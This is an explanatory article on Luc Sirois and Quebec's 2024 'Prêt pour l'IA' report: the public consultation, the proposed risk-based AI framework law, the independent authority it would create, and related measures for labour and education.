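# Luc Sirois and "Prêt pour l'IA": Quebec's proposal for an AI framework law

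## Luc Sirois, his office and the 2023 consultation on AI

Luc Sirois is the Chief Innovator of Quebec (*innovateur en chef du Québec*), a post he has held since the provincial government created it in December 2020. He also runs the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, which advises the government on how to make companies and society more innovative. In April 2023 the government asked the Conseil to lead a public consultation, called the "collective reflection", on how Quebec should govern artificial intelligence. The Conseil delivered its report in January 2024 and published it on 5 February.

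Two members of the Conseil's staff, Sarah Gagnon-Turcotte and Réjean Roy, were the report's principal authors. *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI") makes 12 priority recommendations and 25 complementary ones (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024). The first is that Quebec begin work on a framework law for AI, which would set principles, scope and powers and leave the detailed rules to later regulations. The advice is notable partly because it came from an organisation whose business is to promote innovation. The Conseil told the government that years of laissez-faire in AI had done harm, and that Quebec should set limits for both companies and public bodies.

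### Sirois's career

Sirois grew up in Saint-Jean-sur-Richelieu, south of Montreal, and graduated in electrical engineering from McGill University in 1992. He told Dougherty (2023), in *Leading the charge for innovation in Quebec*, that "the magic of 'black boxes' that do things" drew him to the subject. He worked for the telephone company Bell, studied communications and journalism at the Université de Montréal, and earned an MBA at Harvard. He then joined the consulting firm McKinsey, which sent him to several cities in North America and Europe.

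Back in Montreal, Sirois co-founded Resonant Medical, which built a 3D ultrasound system for radiotherapy. It located a tumour at the moment of treatment so that the operator could adjust the beam and spare the surrounding tissue. A McGill researcher had invented the underlying technology, yet the hospital where he had developed it received the company coolly. *La révolution de l'innovation pour l'avenir des nations* (Unger and Sirois, 2024), the write-up of a talk by Sirois, recounts that the team had to get into the research site almost by stealth. Sirois and his partners sold the company, and he moved to Telus Health, the health business of a large telecommunications firm. There he watched well-funded digital health projects run for eighteen months and fail, and he concluded that such projects should proceed in short, adaptable steps.

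In 2012 he co-founded Hacking Health, a movement whose weekend events bring together 200 to 300 clinicians, engineers, designers and patients to build working projects. It spread to more than 50 cities. He later led Prompt, a non-profit that sets up partnerships between companies and public researchers. The OECD's speaker biography, *Luc Sirois*, also lists a doctorate from the University of Strasbourg, an associate professorship at the business school HEC Montréal and the founding chairmanship of Axelys, an organisation that helps bring public research to market.

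In most of these stories, institutions obstruct a useful invention. "The medical world is very strict and rigid and conformist," Sirois told Dougherty. This background is unusual for someone who would oversee a call for new legislation. It may also explain why the consultation had people from many professions work in the same room, though Sirois did not make that connection himself.

### The Conseil and what it can do

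Pierre Fitzgibbon, then economy minister, announced the Conseil and Sirois's appointment on 10 December 2020. According to the Ministère de l'Économie et de l'Innovation's *Québec se dote d'un Conseil de l'innovation pour accompagner les entreprises* (2020), the new body was to increase the economic and social returns of innovation, spread good practice among companies and researchers, and measure Quebec's performance against the best in the world. Sophie D'Amours, rector of Université Laval, became its chair. Sirois was the first Chief Innovator and still held the title on 1 December 2026, when 98.5 Montréal interviewed him for *La culture d'innovation, c'est d'avoir le goût de se dépasser*.

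On its website, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec describes itself as "acting primarily as an advisory committee", with a permanent staff. It cannot make regulations, inspect companies or impose penalties, and the minister is free to ignore its advice but sometimes takes it. The Conseil's *Rapport d'impact 2021-2026* (2026) gives the example of 13 recommendations on support for corporate research, which the government drew on when it merged eight existing measures into a single tax credit.

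The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec depends on the government for money and mandates. In its pre-budget brief, *Budget 2026-2027*, it asked for $4.8 million a year over three years, the same as its operating budget for 2025–26. The economy ministry evaluates its results, and an assistant deputy minister attends its board meetings as an observer. The government's description of the collective reflection as "non-partisan" therefore refers to political parties and does not imply that the organiser was independent of the ministry.

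The Conseil also had a stake in the spread of AI. Forum IA Québec, an AI organisation, had joined it on 31 January 2023, less than three months before the mandate. The Conseil's AI team works to speed up the adoption of AI by companies and public organisations, and Gagnon-Turcotte, who was in charge of the collective reflection, was director for the adoption of innovation and artificial intelligence. The team therefore knew the field well, but this also meant that people whose daily work was to promote AI wrote the recommendations for limiting it.

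### What Sirois said about AI up to January 2024

Sirois was making an economic case for innovation before he took an interest in governing AI, and he makes it at greater length. When he was appointed in 2020, he said the ambition was to make Quebec one of the most innovative societies in the world. In 2023 he told Dougherty that the province had talented people and plenty of venture capital, but too few engineers and a worrying decline in research and development. He had earlier told *La Presse* that he hoped the number of start-ups would double. He treats AI as another means to prosperity. In his preface to the report, he calls it a lever ("levier") of economic and social development, and he presents the document partly as a guide for companies that want to succeed in a world changed by AI.

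He says much less about risk. In the preface, he predicts that AI "will no doubt upend every sphere of human activity", and he singles out work, democracy, the environment and culture. "We must make sure that it will be for the better," he adds. He wants a governance framework that both protects rights and freedoms and encourages innovation. He does not describe any particular harm or how one might come about. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy provided the examples in the report's summary of damage already under way (disinformation, discrimination and surveillance). They also made the argument that clear rules would help companies by winning public trust and making the legal environment predictable.

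Sirois had been just as measured the summer before. Dougherty reports that Sirois shared some of the concerns of Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who founded the Montreal institute Mila and has warned that humans could lose control of AI. It is unclear which concerns he shared. Sirois said there was "a lot of good" in AI, "but let's make sure to have responsible mechanisms", which does not commit him to Bengio's view of the most extreme dangers.

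In his preface, Sirois calls the governance of AI a pressing question ("question pressante") and praises the government for reacting quickly. He describes the collective reflection as a first step, hopes the report will begin a wider discussion, and asks readers to do everything in their power to carry out its recommendations. He gives no deadline, and he writes of a "governance framework" without mentioning a law. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy are firmer in the body of the report, where they say work on the framework law should start without delay ("sans tarder"). Frantz Saintellemy, a technology executive and Conseil board member, also goes further than Sirois in a second preface, explicitly asking for appropriate regulation.

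### From an open letter to a mandate

Quebec had already done a similar exercise in 2017 and 2018, when experts and citizens drew up the Montréal Declaration, ten principles for responsible AI that organisations can adopt voluntarily. Several people who answered the Conseil's questionnaire in 2023 cited it as a model, and Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy name it as a possible source of principles for the framework law.

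The immediate prompt was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. Bengio and several hundred other figures in AI and technology signed it on 29 March 2023 (Mila, 2023). They asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy open their summary with this appeal, then turn to the government's decision to act.

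Two weeks later, on 12 April, experts from Quebec's AI sector met elected members of the province's parties. Frédéric Beauchemin, the opposition Liberals' innovation critic, met experts at Mila at the minister's invitation. In the Aile parlementaire du Parti libéral du Québec's *Déclaration du porte-parole de l'opposition officielle en matière d'innovation*, he then called for a national public discussion and urged the governing party to be transparent.

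Fitzgibbon made the Conseil's mandate official on 27 April. The announcement, *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie, 2023), promised expert groups, public forums and publication of their results, with recommendations possibly in the autumn. Sirois said in it that the exercise would give Quebec a vision "both responsible and ambitious". The government never undertook to legislate. Fitzgibbon said it would decide on the next steps once the consultation was over, and the *Cahier de réflexion* (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2023), a discussion booklet from June, likewise gives the purpose as informing the authorities' decisions on public policy.

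### Themes, co-leads and experts

On 4 May the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023) announced six themes and a three-phase plan to consult experts, hear civil society in public forums, and then write a report. The Conseil had chosen the themes with its client, the economy ministry. The original plan was to have two leaders per theme, but by the end there were 15 "co-leads". The Conseil's *Rapport d'activités final* (2024) lists them with their institutions.

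| Theme | Co-leads |
|---|---|
| Governance framework for AI; Quebec's role in international AI governance (two themes) | Sophie Larivière-Mantha (Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec), Anne Sophie Hulin (Université de Sherbrooke), Valérie Pisano (Mila), Catherine Régis (Global Partnership on AI) |
| Investment in research and the private sector | Rémi Quirion (Fonds de recherche du Québec), Julien Billot (Scale AI), Luc Vinet (IVADO) |
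| Use of AI by the state | Kathy Malas (CISSS de la Montérégie-Ouest, a regional health authority), Monique Brodeur (Conseil supérieur de l'éducation), Robert Luong (Hydro-Québec) |
| Work and employment | Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin (CIRANO, a research centre), Éric Gingras (Centrale des syndicats du Québec, a union federation) |
| Other effects on society | Lyse Langlois (OBVIA, an observatory on the social effects of AI), Jocelyn Maclure (Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie), Sophie Fallaha (CEIMIA, an AI expertise centre) |

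The group included a union leader, ethicists and the head of a professional order, but many of the other members ran institutions that develop, fund or study AI. The overlap between members' work and the questions they considered was clearest in the theme on investment, which dealt with how public money should support AI. Quirion and Billot knew this subject unusually well, and their institutions stood to gain from their group's advice. Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist and a member of the Conseil's board, represented the province's research funding agency, and Billot headed a Canadian innovation cluster for AI adoption.

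Work began in May 2023, when the co-leads and the Conseil met to decide what each theme should cover. Together they then chose experts for their technical or social knowledge of AI, seeking a range of disciplines, professions and workplaces. Nearly 250 people from industry, the civil service and non-profit organisations took part in more than 25 meetings and workshops between May and October. The workshops were meant to test hypotheses against further research, draft preliminary recommendations, examine disagreements and judge how a proposal would affect different groups. The organisers also held interviews and discussion groups on particular points.

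Alongside the workshops, the Conseil's researchers wrote five papers reviewing areas such as the law that already applied to AI in Quebec and public investment in research. They drew on literature reviews, interviews and documents from outside bodies, including the Quebec bar. They also held a workshop with more than a dozen ministries to find out what the government was already doing, and seven of them supplied lists of reports or projects.

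### The public questionnaire

Because places in the workshops were limited, the Conseil also put a questionnaire online from 8 June to 14 July 2023. The launch notice, *Intelligence artificielle* (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2023), invited anyone interested to answer, personally or for an organisation. Sirois promoted the questionnaire in an open letter in *La Presse*, and the Conseil bought advertising there and in *Le Devoir*. The Conseil received 601 submissions. The analysts discarded those that were incomplete, duplicated or under a false name, and kept 422.

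The people who gave those 422 answers were far from representative of the general population. According to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Analyse des contributions publiques* (2023), 89 percent had a university degree, compared with 34 percent of the general population. Some 82 percent considered themselves specialists, 29 percent in AI and 53 percent in another field. Montreal was over-represented, and no one from the Côte-Nord region took part. About 23 percent answered for an organisation. Many artists and cultural workers responded after SODEC, Quebec's agency for cultural enterprises, passed on the invitation.

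These respondents were hopeful about AI but still wanted the government to act on it. About 68 percent expected it to have a positive effect on their own lives within five years, and 21 percent expected a negative one. When they chose the main risks, 20 percent of the answers were manipulation of public opinion and 19 percent were threats to the security of people, institutions and nations, but only 7 percent were jobs and 4 percent the environment. Respondents could also add a longer comment on one of the six themes, and a fifth of those 365 comments concerned jobs. The low figure for jobs among the main risks may therefore reflect how people ranked the listed risks more than a lack of concern about employment.

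When asked how Quebec should regulate AI, 34.8 percent of respondents chose legal liability for AI applications, the most common answer, while 14.5 percent chose audits and controls and 14.2 percent chose standards and certification. On a separate question about reducing risk, 52.4 percent wanted the government to identify potentially risky applications and regulate them according to the severity of the risk, without banning them outright. The framework law that the report later proposed rests on a similar principle. Many respondents added that Quebec could combine the options. Between 80 and 85 percent rated each government action on the list as urgent or very urgent, except the promotion of scientific and technical studies, which 55 percent rated that way.

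Respondents' written comments show much less agreement than the percentages suggest. Among those who favoured liability, some feared the power of the industry and wanted to hold developers responsible, while others feared the state and preferred to hold users responsible. A small minority opposed any regulation, and another wanted a general moratorium. Some thought Quebec would damage its industry by acting alone, and others thought it could influence international standards by going first. The analysts found it hard to identify a consensus beyond statements of principle, even among the majority who wanted rules in proportion to risk. Several respondents also doubted that the government had the expertise to regulate AI.

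The analysts write that their synthesis does not reflect public opinion, because the sample was not representative of Quebec's population, and that they did not verify respondents' identities after the questionnaire closed. Their stated aim was to gather ideas and arguments from well-informed people. A consultation of this kind is a good way to learn what interested people and organisations want, what objections officials had missed and where specialists disagree. Only a survey of a representative sample could establish how many Quebecers want an AI law, or how worried they are, because people who had no opinion, no time or no knowledge of the invitation did not respond to the consultation. The views of the 250 experts cannot be taken as public opinion either, since the organisers chose them for their knowledge.

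### The forum and the final report

The last public stage of the consultation was a forum on 2 November 2023 at the Centre Mont-Royal. It opened with a fable that ChatGPT had written in the style of La Fontaine, in which a fox argues for leaving technology alone and an owl argues for rules. In the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Cahier de participation* (2023), Sirois told participants that they were doing the nation an important service. Experts then presented the preliminary findings and recommendations for each theme and took questions, and the audience could comment through an online chat and a digital message wall.

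The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec usually gives the forum's attendance as about 1,500, but its activity report shows that this was the number of people who registered, of whom about 250 came in person. The questionnaire had closed in July, early enough for its results to feed into the later workshops. By the time of the forum in November, however, the experts had already formed their main proposals. The public could react to that direction and perhaps adjust it, but the forum came late for anyone who wanted a different one.

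After the forum, the Conseil and the co-leads reviewed the material in joint sessions and agreed on the recommendations. Some co-leads also wrote longer reports on their own themes. The Conseil posted these online with its research papers, the workshop notes and the contributions of respondents who agreed to publication, so outsiders can compare much of the raw material with the conclusions. Sirois wrote in his preface that the scale of the exercise was still unequalled in the world, but he offered no comparison.

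The Conseil originally aimed to finish in autumn 2023. It submitted the report to the economy ministry in January 2024, committed to following up on the recommendations, and published it on 5 February.

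## The proposed framework law and the bodies to apply it

The first chapter of *Prêt pour l'IA* sets out the framework law (RP-1) and the independent authority that would apply it (RP-2). Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy base their case against laissez-faire on the history of the internet. In 1999 Françoise Bertrand, of Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, said that regulating new media would not advance the aims of the Broadcasting Act. Governments long kept to this wait-and-see approach, which Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy blame for the mass exploitation of personal data, the collapse of traditional media and the spread of online harassment.

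Many of Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy's ideas came from the expert group on governance. Its leaders, Anne-Sophie Hulin and Sophie Larivière-Mantha, finished their own report in late October 2023, and it appears in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle*. The experts went into more detail than Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy later did, and were bolder on some points.

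### The gap in existing law

Human rights law, civil liability, administrative law and the federal and provincial privacy statutes already applied to the people and organisations that built or used AI in Quebec. But these rules were hard to enforce when nobody could readily explain a system's results. If an algorithm ranked female job applicants lower, for example, a rejected applicant would have to prove the bias, probably without access to the model or its data. The law did not clearly define how to prove it or what compensation should follow. It was also unclear who would be liable, since a developer, a seller and a professional who relied on the result might each have played a part.

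Quebec's 2021 privacy reform, usually called Law 25, included rules on automated decisions. Members of the expert group pointed out that these rules protect people only when a decision is entirely automated. People may lose this protection if a manager reads and signs off on a computer's recommendations, even if the manager never departs from them. The experts also found no limits on the use of sensitive information for profiling, no standards for the quality of training data and no duties for the designers of AI systems.

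The experts chose not to rely on judges to fill some of these gaps case by case, because case law develops slowly and unevenly and because the courts would be making choices that the experts thought belonged in political debate.

### What the law would contain

The law would begin with guiding principles, which would also be used to interpret other rules that apply to AI. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy concede that civil servants and companies find the Montréal Declaration's principles hard to put into practice. They cite one attempt, a prototype code of ethics in which researchers and professional orders turned the principles into specific amendments for the health professions.

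RC-2 would make transparency one of the principles. This could become a legal right for people to be told explicitly when they are interacting with an AI system while receiving a service from a public body or company. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also see compulsory disclosure of AI-generated content as a key defence against deepfakes.

RC-1 sets four objectives for the whole framework: democratic roots, priority for protecting Quebecers and their communities, responsible innovation, and agile networked governance. Protection and innovation may conflict, but Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy insist that Quebec can have both, and they write the French word for "and" in capitals for emphasis.

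The law would cover public bodies, companies and individuals, whether they develop, distribute or use AI. Their obligations would grow with the risk. Sector-specific regulations could set minimum criteria for a system, or require an organisation to identify, assess and reduce the risks it creates. The state could also require audits, in which a public agency or private firm checks a system against expert standards. An audit might cover technical matters such as reliability and impartiality, or effects in one field, such as elections. The government would still have to decide who may carry out an audit, when the law requires one and which standards apply.

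Penalties would vary with the size of the company. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy wanted them to discourage web giants from taking excessive risks without making Quebec unattractive to start-ups. The experts doubted that fines would be enough, because a large company can treat them as an operating cost, as some polluters do. They suggested that the state should also be able to order a system off the market or have a model destroyed.

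The experts went further in helping people harmed by AI. They proposed a right to object, open even to people whom a system did not directly affect, and a lighter or reversed burden of proof. They acknowledged that this would be hard to reconcile with their proposed presumption that organisations following recognised technical standards comply with the law. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy would have the authority handle complaints, but they do not take up the change in the burden of proof. This is a weakness in the proposal, since difficulty of proof is the first legal gap they describe.

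### Four levels of risk

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy wanted the law to regulate the uses of AI and, with one exception, not the technology itself. Image recognition can sort products on an assembly line or identify a face at an airport, and the same rules are unlikely to suit both. They proposed four levels of risk, which closely follow the European Union's draft AI Act.

| Level | Treatment | Examples from the report |
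|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Outright ban | Surveillance of a population; manipulation of children or vulnerable people; scoring citizens by their behaviour |
| High | Binding rules | Biometric identification in regulated sectors such as aviation or health; management of infrastructure |
| Limited | Minimum standards of transparency | An online chatbot that serves customers |
| Minimal or none | No particular control | Restaurant booking; automatic sorting of products from an assembly line |

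The scheme depends on putting each use in the right level. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy admit that this will be hard and that nobody can anticipate every risk. They illustrate the levels but give no test for borderline cases. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's experts had suggested criteria: whether a system affects one group disproportionately, whether people can escape its results, whether there is an imbalance of power, and how hard it would be to correct the effects. They also noted a criticism from the academic literature that regulators who accept bias as part of how a technology works may start to weigh even serious harm against economic gain, and so come to treat such harm as normal.

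Foundation models are the exception because they have no single use, which makes them hard to place in a scheme that classifies uses. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, who name GPT-3, LLaMA and DALL-E as examples, write that it could be prudent to have specific rules for such systems "to avoid a loss of control". The experts added that errors in a foundation model pass into every application built on it, and that if many organisations rely on the same model, their actions may converge and destabilise a market. They also said that some models develop abilities their designers did not foresee.

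This part of the proposal is tentative. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy do not say how powerful a model must be to need special rules, or what those rules would require. The experts also acknowledged that Quebec had no large AI companies of its own, so the rules would mostly have applied to foreign developers. A province could probably regulate them only through the sale and use of their products in its territory.

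### An example: software that looks for burnout

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy describe a tool that uses screen captures to determine whether a worker has, or may soon have, burnout or a mental illness. They call it very risky because existing algorithms are imprecise and misuse of the results could devastate a person's life. They add that a voluntary code of conduct would suit software that optimises work schedules much better than software that assesses mental health.

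They do not assign the tool to one of the four levels. Judging from their examples, high risk seems the best fit. Someone could argue for a ban because unacceptable uses include surveillance of a population, but that phrase suggests mass monitoring more than an employer monitoring its staff. The experts' criteria also point to a high level of risk. An employer has power over its workers, who can hardly refuse to be monitored, and a suspicion of mental illness is hard to undo once managers have acted on it.

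If an insurance company in Montreal bought such a tool from a local developer, the law would cover both companies. Regulations could oblige the developer to assess and reduce the risk of false results, and might require an audit before the insurer used the tool. The auditor could test how often the software mistakes an unproductive week for depression, and whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Legislators or the authority, not the auditor, would have to decide whether an employer should be looking for mental illness at all, and they would do so when they drew the line between high and unacceptable risk.

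Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy's wording of the right to be told protects a person who is receiving a service, and an employee under observation is not receiving one. The experts' version comes closer to covering the employee, because it would require notice to users whenever an AI system affects their rights. Law 25's rules on automated decisions might not help either if a human manager made the final decision.

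An employee who found out about the tool could complain to the independent authority, which could inspect the insurer and penalise it. The authority could also work with the Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy regulator. But to win compensation in court, the employee would have to show that the software made an error and that the error caused the harm, unless legislators had adopted the lighter burden of proof the experts proposed.

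### The independent authority

Under RP-2, a body independent of the executive (the premier, ministers and their departments) would apply the law. The body would carry out inspections, certify systems, handle complaints, impose administrative penalties and write at least some of the regulations. It would also follow technical developments, educate the public and help organisations comply. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy leave open whether Quebec should create a new body or choose an existing one. They note that Spain had set up an AI agency in August 2023, ahead of the EU law, while France was considering giving the job to its data protection authority.

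"Prêt pour l'IA" takes its models for the law and the bodies from Quebec. The Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), the financial markets regulator, is a precedent for giving a specialised body wide powers. It applies many statutes on matters such as insurance and securities, and several of them let it make regulations. The Office des professions oversees Quebec's regulated professions under the Code des professions, itself a framework law with 25 more specific laws attached to it. The Code shows how one general law can connect detailed rules for many fields.

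Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy argue that the authority should be independent mainly so that it can act quickly. If a system became more capable, the authority could move it to a higher risk level without waiting for a new law. It could also run "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test a product on a small scale, for a limited time and under supervision, with relief from certain rules. The drawback is that unelected officials would make important decisions. To address this, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy propose that the authority consult interested parties and citizens on every draft regulation, and suggest that the law could provide for periodic review of the authority's mandate. The experts wanted members of the National Assembly to regularly review the law, the regulations and the authority's decisions.

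The experts agreed that Quebec needed such a body, but some worried about its cost. Inspection, complaints and penalties would have to be handled completely separately to protect people's rights, which could require separate teams. Others feared duplication with federal institutions, or a slow, cumbersome network. The group kept the proposal and asked for substantial funding. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy give no budget for the authority and leave its exact powers and resources to later work.

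Under networked governance, existing regulators would remain responsible for their own fields. The authority would coordinate bodies such as the privacy regulator, the human rights commission, the consumer protection office, the ombudsman and the AMF. It would help them update their rules and investigate cases involving AI, and would draw on their knowledge. This makes sense because AI is used in banks, hospitals and shops, and a single new regulator would have to learn how each field works. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggest that the authority might "direct" other regulators' work on AI, but they do not explain how it would do so if a regulator disagreed.

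### The forum, parliament and the steering committee

RC-3 calls for a permanent forum in which the AI sector, regulators and civil society would discuss the technology. The forum, which the authority might host, would have no decision-making power. Its model is the consultation forum of Quebec's health and welfare commissioner, where 18 citizens from across the province and nine experts deliberate three to five times a year. Members serve for three years, so they have time to learn about a subject together, unlike the people who answered the Conseil's one-off questionnaire.

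Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also wanted better-informed decision-makers. Their recommendation RC-4 is to train provincial and municipal officials and regulators' staff. Outside the numbered recommendations, they suggest that the National Assembly could ask an existing parliamentary committee to study AI or set up a cross-party one. They cite the British All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group founded in 2017 that gathers evidence and holds round tables.

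All this would take years, so *Prêt pour l'IA* recommends setting up a transitional steering committee within three months of the report's submission, or by about April 2024 (RP-12). Its members would include AI experts, civil servants, regulators and people from companies and civil society. They would mainly write an action plan setting out who should carry out each recommendation and by when. They could also publish guidance, alert the government to urgent problems and help prepare the law. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy call the committee a "beta" version of the authority. The committee was the only one of these proposals with a firm deadline, so it was the earliest test of whether the government meant to act.

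### Why a provincial law?

The constitution does not assign AI to either level of government. Benoît Pelletier, a constitutional scholar at the University of Ottawa, argued in September 2023 that Quebec could and should make full use of its own powers. Ottawa can regulate AI through its power over international and interprovincial trade, though the courts have limited that power. Quebec has exclusive power over property, civil rights and local or private matters, and had already used it to pass Law 25. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy rely on Pelletier's argument in a footnote. He was also one of the experts the Conseil consulted, so his support was not an independent assessment of the proposal.

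The federal Bill C-27, which later lapsed, was still before Parliament when the Conseil finished its report. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have set duties according to risk, but it did not cover public bodies or individuals. The experts thought it would probably not apply to a system developed, sold and used entirely within Quebec. A provincial law could therefore have covered a local company's chatbot, or software that a Quebec ministry used to assess claims. Pelletier called the bill "very timid when it comes to artificial intelligence" and thought it left the provinces ample room to lead. AI Governance and Safety Canada warned in a brief to the federal committee studying the bill that it would not protect Canadians if it left gaps in its coverage of government, political parties and open-source systems.

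The experts also disliked how much C-27 left to later regulations. The bill did not define the "high-impact" systems at its centre, and it did not require the government to make the regulations or give a date for them. It would also have let the minister ban a system that posed a serious and imminent risk of harm. Quebec's framework law would also have left a great deal to regulations, but an independent authority would have written many of them after public consultation. This addresses the worry about ministerial discretion, but it would not prevent long delays unless the law set deadlines, which Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy do not propose.

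Pelletier shows that Quebec may legislate, but a separate law could still be unwise. *Ready for AI*, a February 2024 summary by the law firm BLG, praised the Conseil's rigour but predicted "interoperability challenges" between a Quebec bill and those under study elsewhere. A company selling the same product in Montreal, Toronto and Paris might have to classify it three times. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy reply that Quebec should align its law with federal and international rules and draw on common technical standards. They add that alignment does not require identical laws and that Quebec may go further than others. Shared standards would reduce the extra work for companies, but each Quebec provision that went further would increase it.

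The experts judged the European model the most promising, partly because they expected it to influence markets worldwide. The European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). An amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which Quebec's scheme most resembles, until December 2027 and August 2028.

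Small companies make up most of Quebec's AI sector, and many have already said they lacked the skills and money to comply with the new privacy rules. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy would limit the burden through graded duties and penalties, and say any new obligations should come with support. Obvia's *Le Québec se positionne à l'égard de l'IA* (2024) backs a Quebec law and suggests that researchers help small firms develop trustworthy AI, which could give those firms a commercial advantage. As a research network, Obvia had an interest in that proposal.

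Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also argue that good regulation can encourage innovation. They borrow an example from Michael Porter, a specialist in industrial strategy. Strict Dutch rules on farm chemicals led flower growers to build closed greenhouses, where plants grow in water and rock wool and need less pesticide and fertiliser. The example does not show that AI rules would lead a ten-person software company to better methods, and Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy do not estimate what the law would cost such a firm.

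## Measures for work, education, research and the public service

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy thought Quebec needed more than a framework law. Nine of their 12 priority recommendations, RP-3 to RP-11, concern how Quebec should prepare for AI and benefit from it. The economic case for them draws on a projection by the consulting firm PwC that strong adoption of AI could raise the productivity of Quebec's organisations by 12 percent by 2035, which could in turn increase GDP by 15 percent. PwC made this projection before the arrival of generative AI tools, which produce text, images or sound on request.

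The projection depends on companies adopting the technology. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also cite a finding that 70 percent of Quebec companies thought AI met none of their needs, so in 2024 the province was far from strong adoption. A GDP figure does not show who would receive the gains. Some workers could lose their jobs even as the economy grew, and RP-3 is mainly about those workers.

### Work

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy accept that AI could relieve labour shortages, take over dangerous or repetitive tasks and help inexperienced staff do skilled work, but they spend more time on the harms. They write that people have long expected machines to replace manual work, and that generative AI now threatens writers, illustrators and voice actors too. Some occupations might disappear, and others might lose status. Many workers could lose bargaining power, particularly women, who often hold jobs that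 are easier to automate, and inequality would then widen.

People who kept their jobs could also be worse off. Without clear limits, employers might use algorithms to manage staff and watch them minute by minute. Workers might lose skills, autonomy or the sense that their work has meaning, and some might be tempted to leave important decisions, and the responsibility for them, to a machine. The Conseil de l’innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle par l’état* records a practical version of this worry from a June 2023 workshop, where participants said health workers should know what to do if an AI system that screens for diabetic eye disease breaks down.

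Under RP-3, the government would quickly begin reviewing labour law and social policy. As part of the review, it would set rules for introducing AI at work so that AI does not reduce workers' autonomy or well-being. It would also rethink the social safety net, especially for people who cannot retrain, and produce early rules for sensitive sectors such as health and education.

This is mostly an agenda for reform, since Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy do not name a statute to amend, a benefit to increase or a practice to forbid. They reproduce questions from François Lamoureux, president of an advisory committee of employers and unions, about who would profit from AI and whether labour standards needed updating, and they leave most of them to the review. RC-5 is more concrete. It would have the government carry out the recommendations of an existing report by Quebec's science ethics commission on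 algorithmic management.

RC-6 would give workers a permanent place to discuss these changes. The Commission des partenaires du marché du travail (CPMT), which advises the government on employment and training, had recently set up a centre of expertise on the digital transition. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy wanted the government to turn this centre into a forum for employers, unions, training institutions and others. Its members would assess the effects of AI on jobs, look for ways to increase the benefits and reduce the harm to workers, and distribute tools for using AI responsibly. The CPMT was a practical choice because it already brought many of these groups together.

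The evidence on jobs is thin, and the main figures, which appear in the chapter on education, come from two international firms. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy cite an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that generative AI could affect about 300 million jobs. By their account, two-thirds of jobs in the United States and Europe could be partly automated and a quarter completely. They also cite the consulting firm McKinsey, which expected that over a decade in the same two regions, demand for manual skills in predictable tasks would fall by almost 30 percent and demand for technological skills would rise by more than 50 percent.

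These are forecasts of what AI could do, and neither is about Quebec. They do not show how many Quebecers would lose their jobs, or in which regions and trades. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also include a counterexample. Accountants saw the spreadsheet as a threat in the 1980s, but it took over their slowest tasks and let them offer more services. The evidence is strong enough to justify a review, but the government could not use it to decide how large a safety net to build.

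The CSN, one of Quebec's main union federations, broadly welcomed the recommendations on the day the report came out. It wanted a framework law as soon as possible, but insisted that unions and the workers they represent be central to both drafting the law and applying it in workplaces. Its president, Caroline Senneville, said that how the law would be put into practice mattered most. She agreed to take part in the review of labour law and called for a right to a human decision, which she said the European Union's data protection regulation already provided. In spring 2023, a teachers' federation affiliated with the CSN had gone further and demanded a moratorium on the development of AI systems.

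Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy had already called for citizens, workers and professionals to help draw up the framework law, and for employees to have a say when their organisation adopted digital technology. Éric Gingras, the head of another union federation, had co-led the theme on work. But the CSN wanted unions to share in decisions about how the law was applied, whereas the CPMT forum would mostly study, discuss and advise. Senneville did not explain how unions could share in those decisions without weakening the independence of the authority that would apply the law.

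The right to a human decision would have gone beyond the text of RP-3. It would help an employee whom software had marked for dismissal if a manager examined the case. But a manager who approved whatever the software recommended could still formally meet the requirement, the same weakness the Conseil's experts had found in Law 25.

### Elections, culture and the environment

The remaining social measures are all complementary recommendations. Élections Québec, which runs the province's elections, would receive more resources to study AI and protect voting from its misuse (RC-7). The Quebec government would use its powers, including legislation, to make French-language and Indigenous works easier to find on streaming platforms (RC-8). It would also press the federal government to stop developers from using artists' work, image or voice without consent (RC-9). RC-10 to RC-12 would fund research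 on AI's environmental footprint, support international methods for measuring it, and help organisations reduce it.

### Education and training

RP-4 would adapt teaching from kindergarten to university so that students could use AI effectively and judge it critically. Young children would learn to ask questions about AI and handle AI-powered toys sensibly. Secondary students would learn the basics of how AI systems work and the biases in human thinking they can exploit. Colleges and universities would extend this teaching to students outside science and technology.

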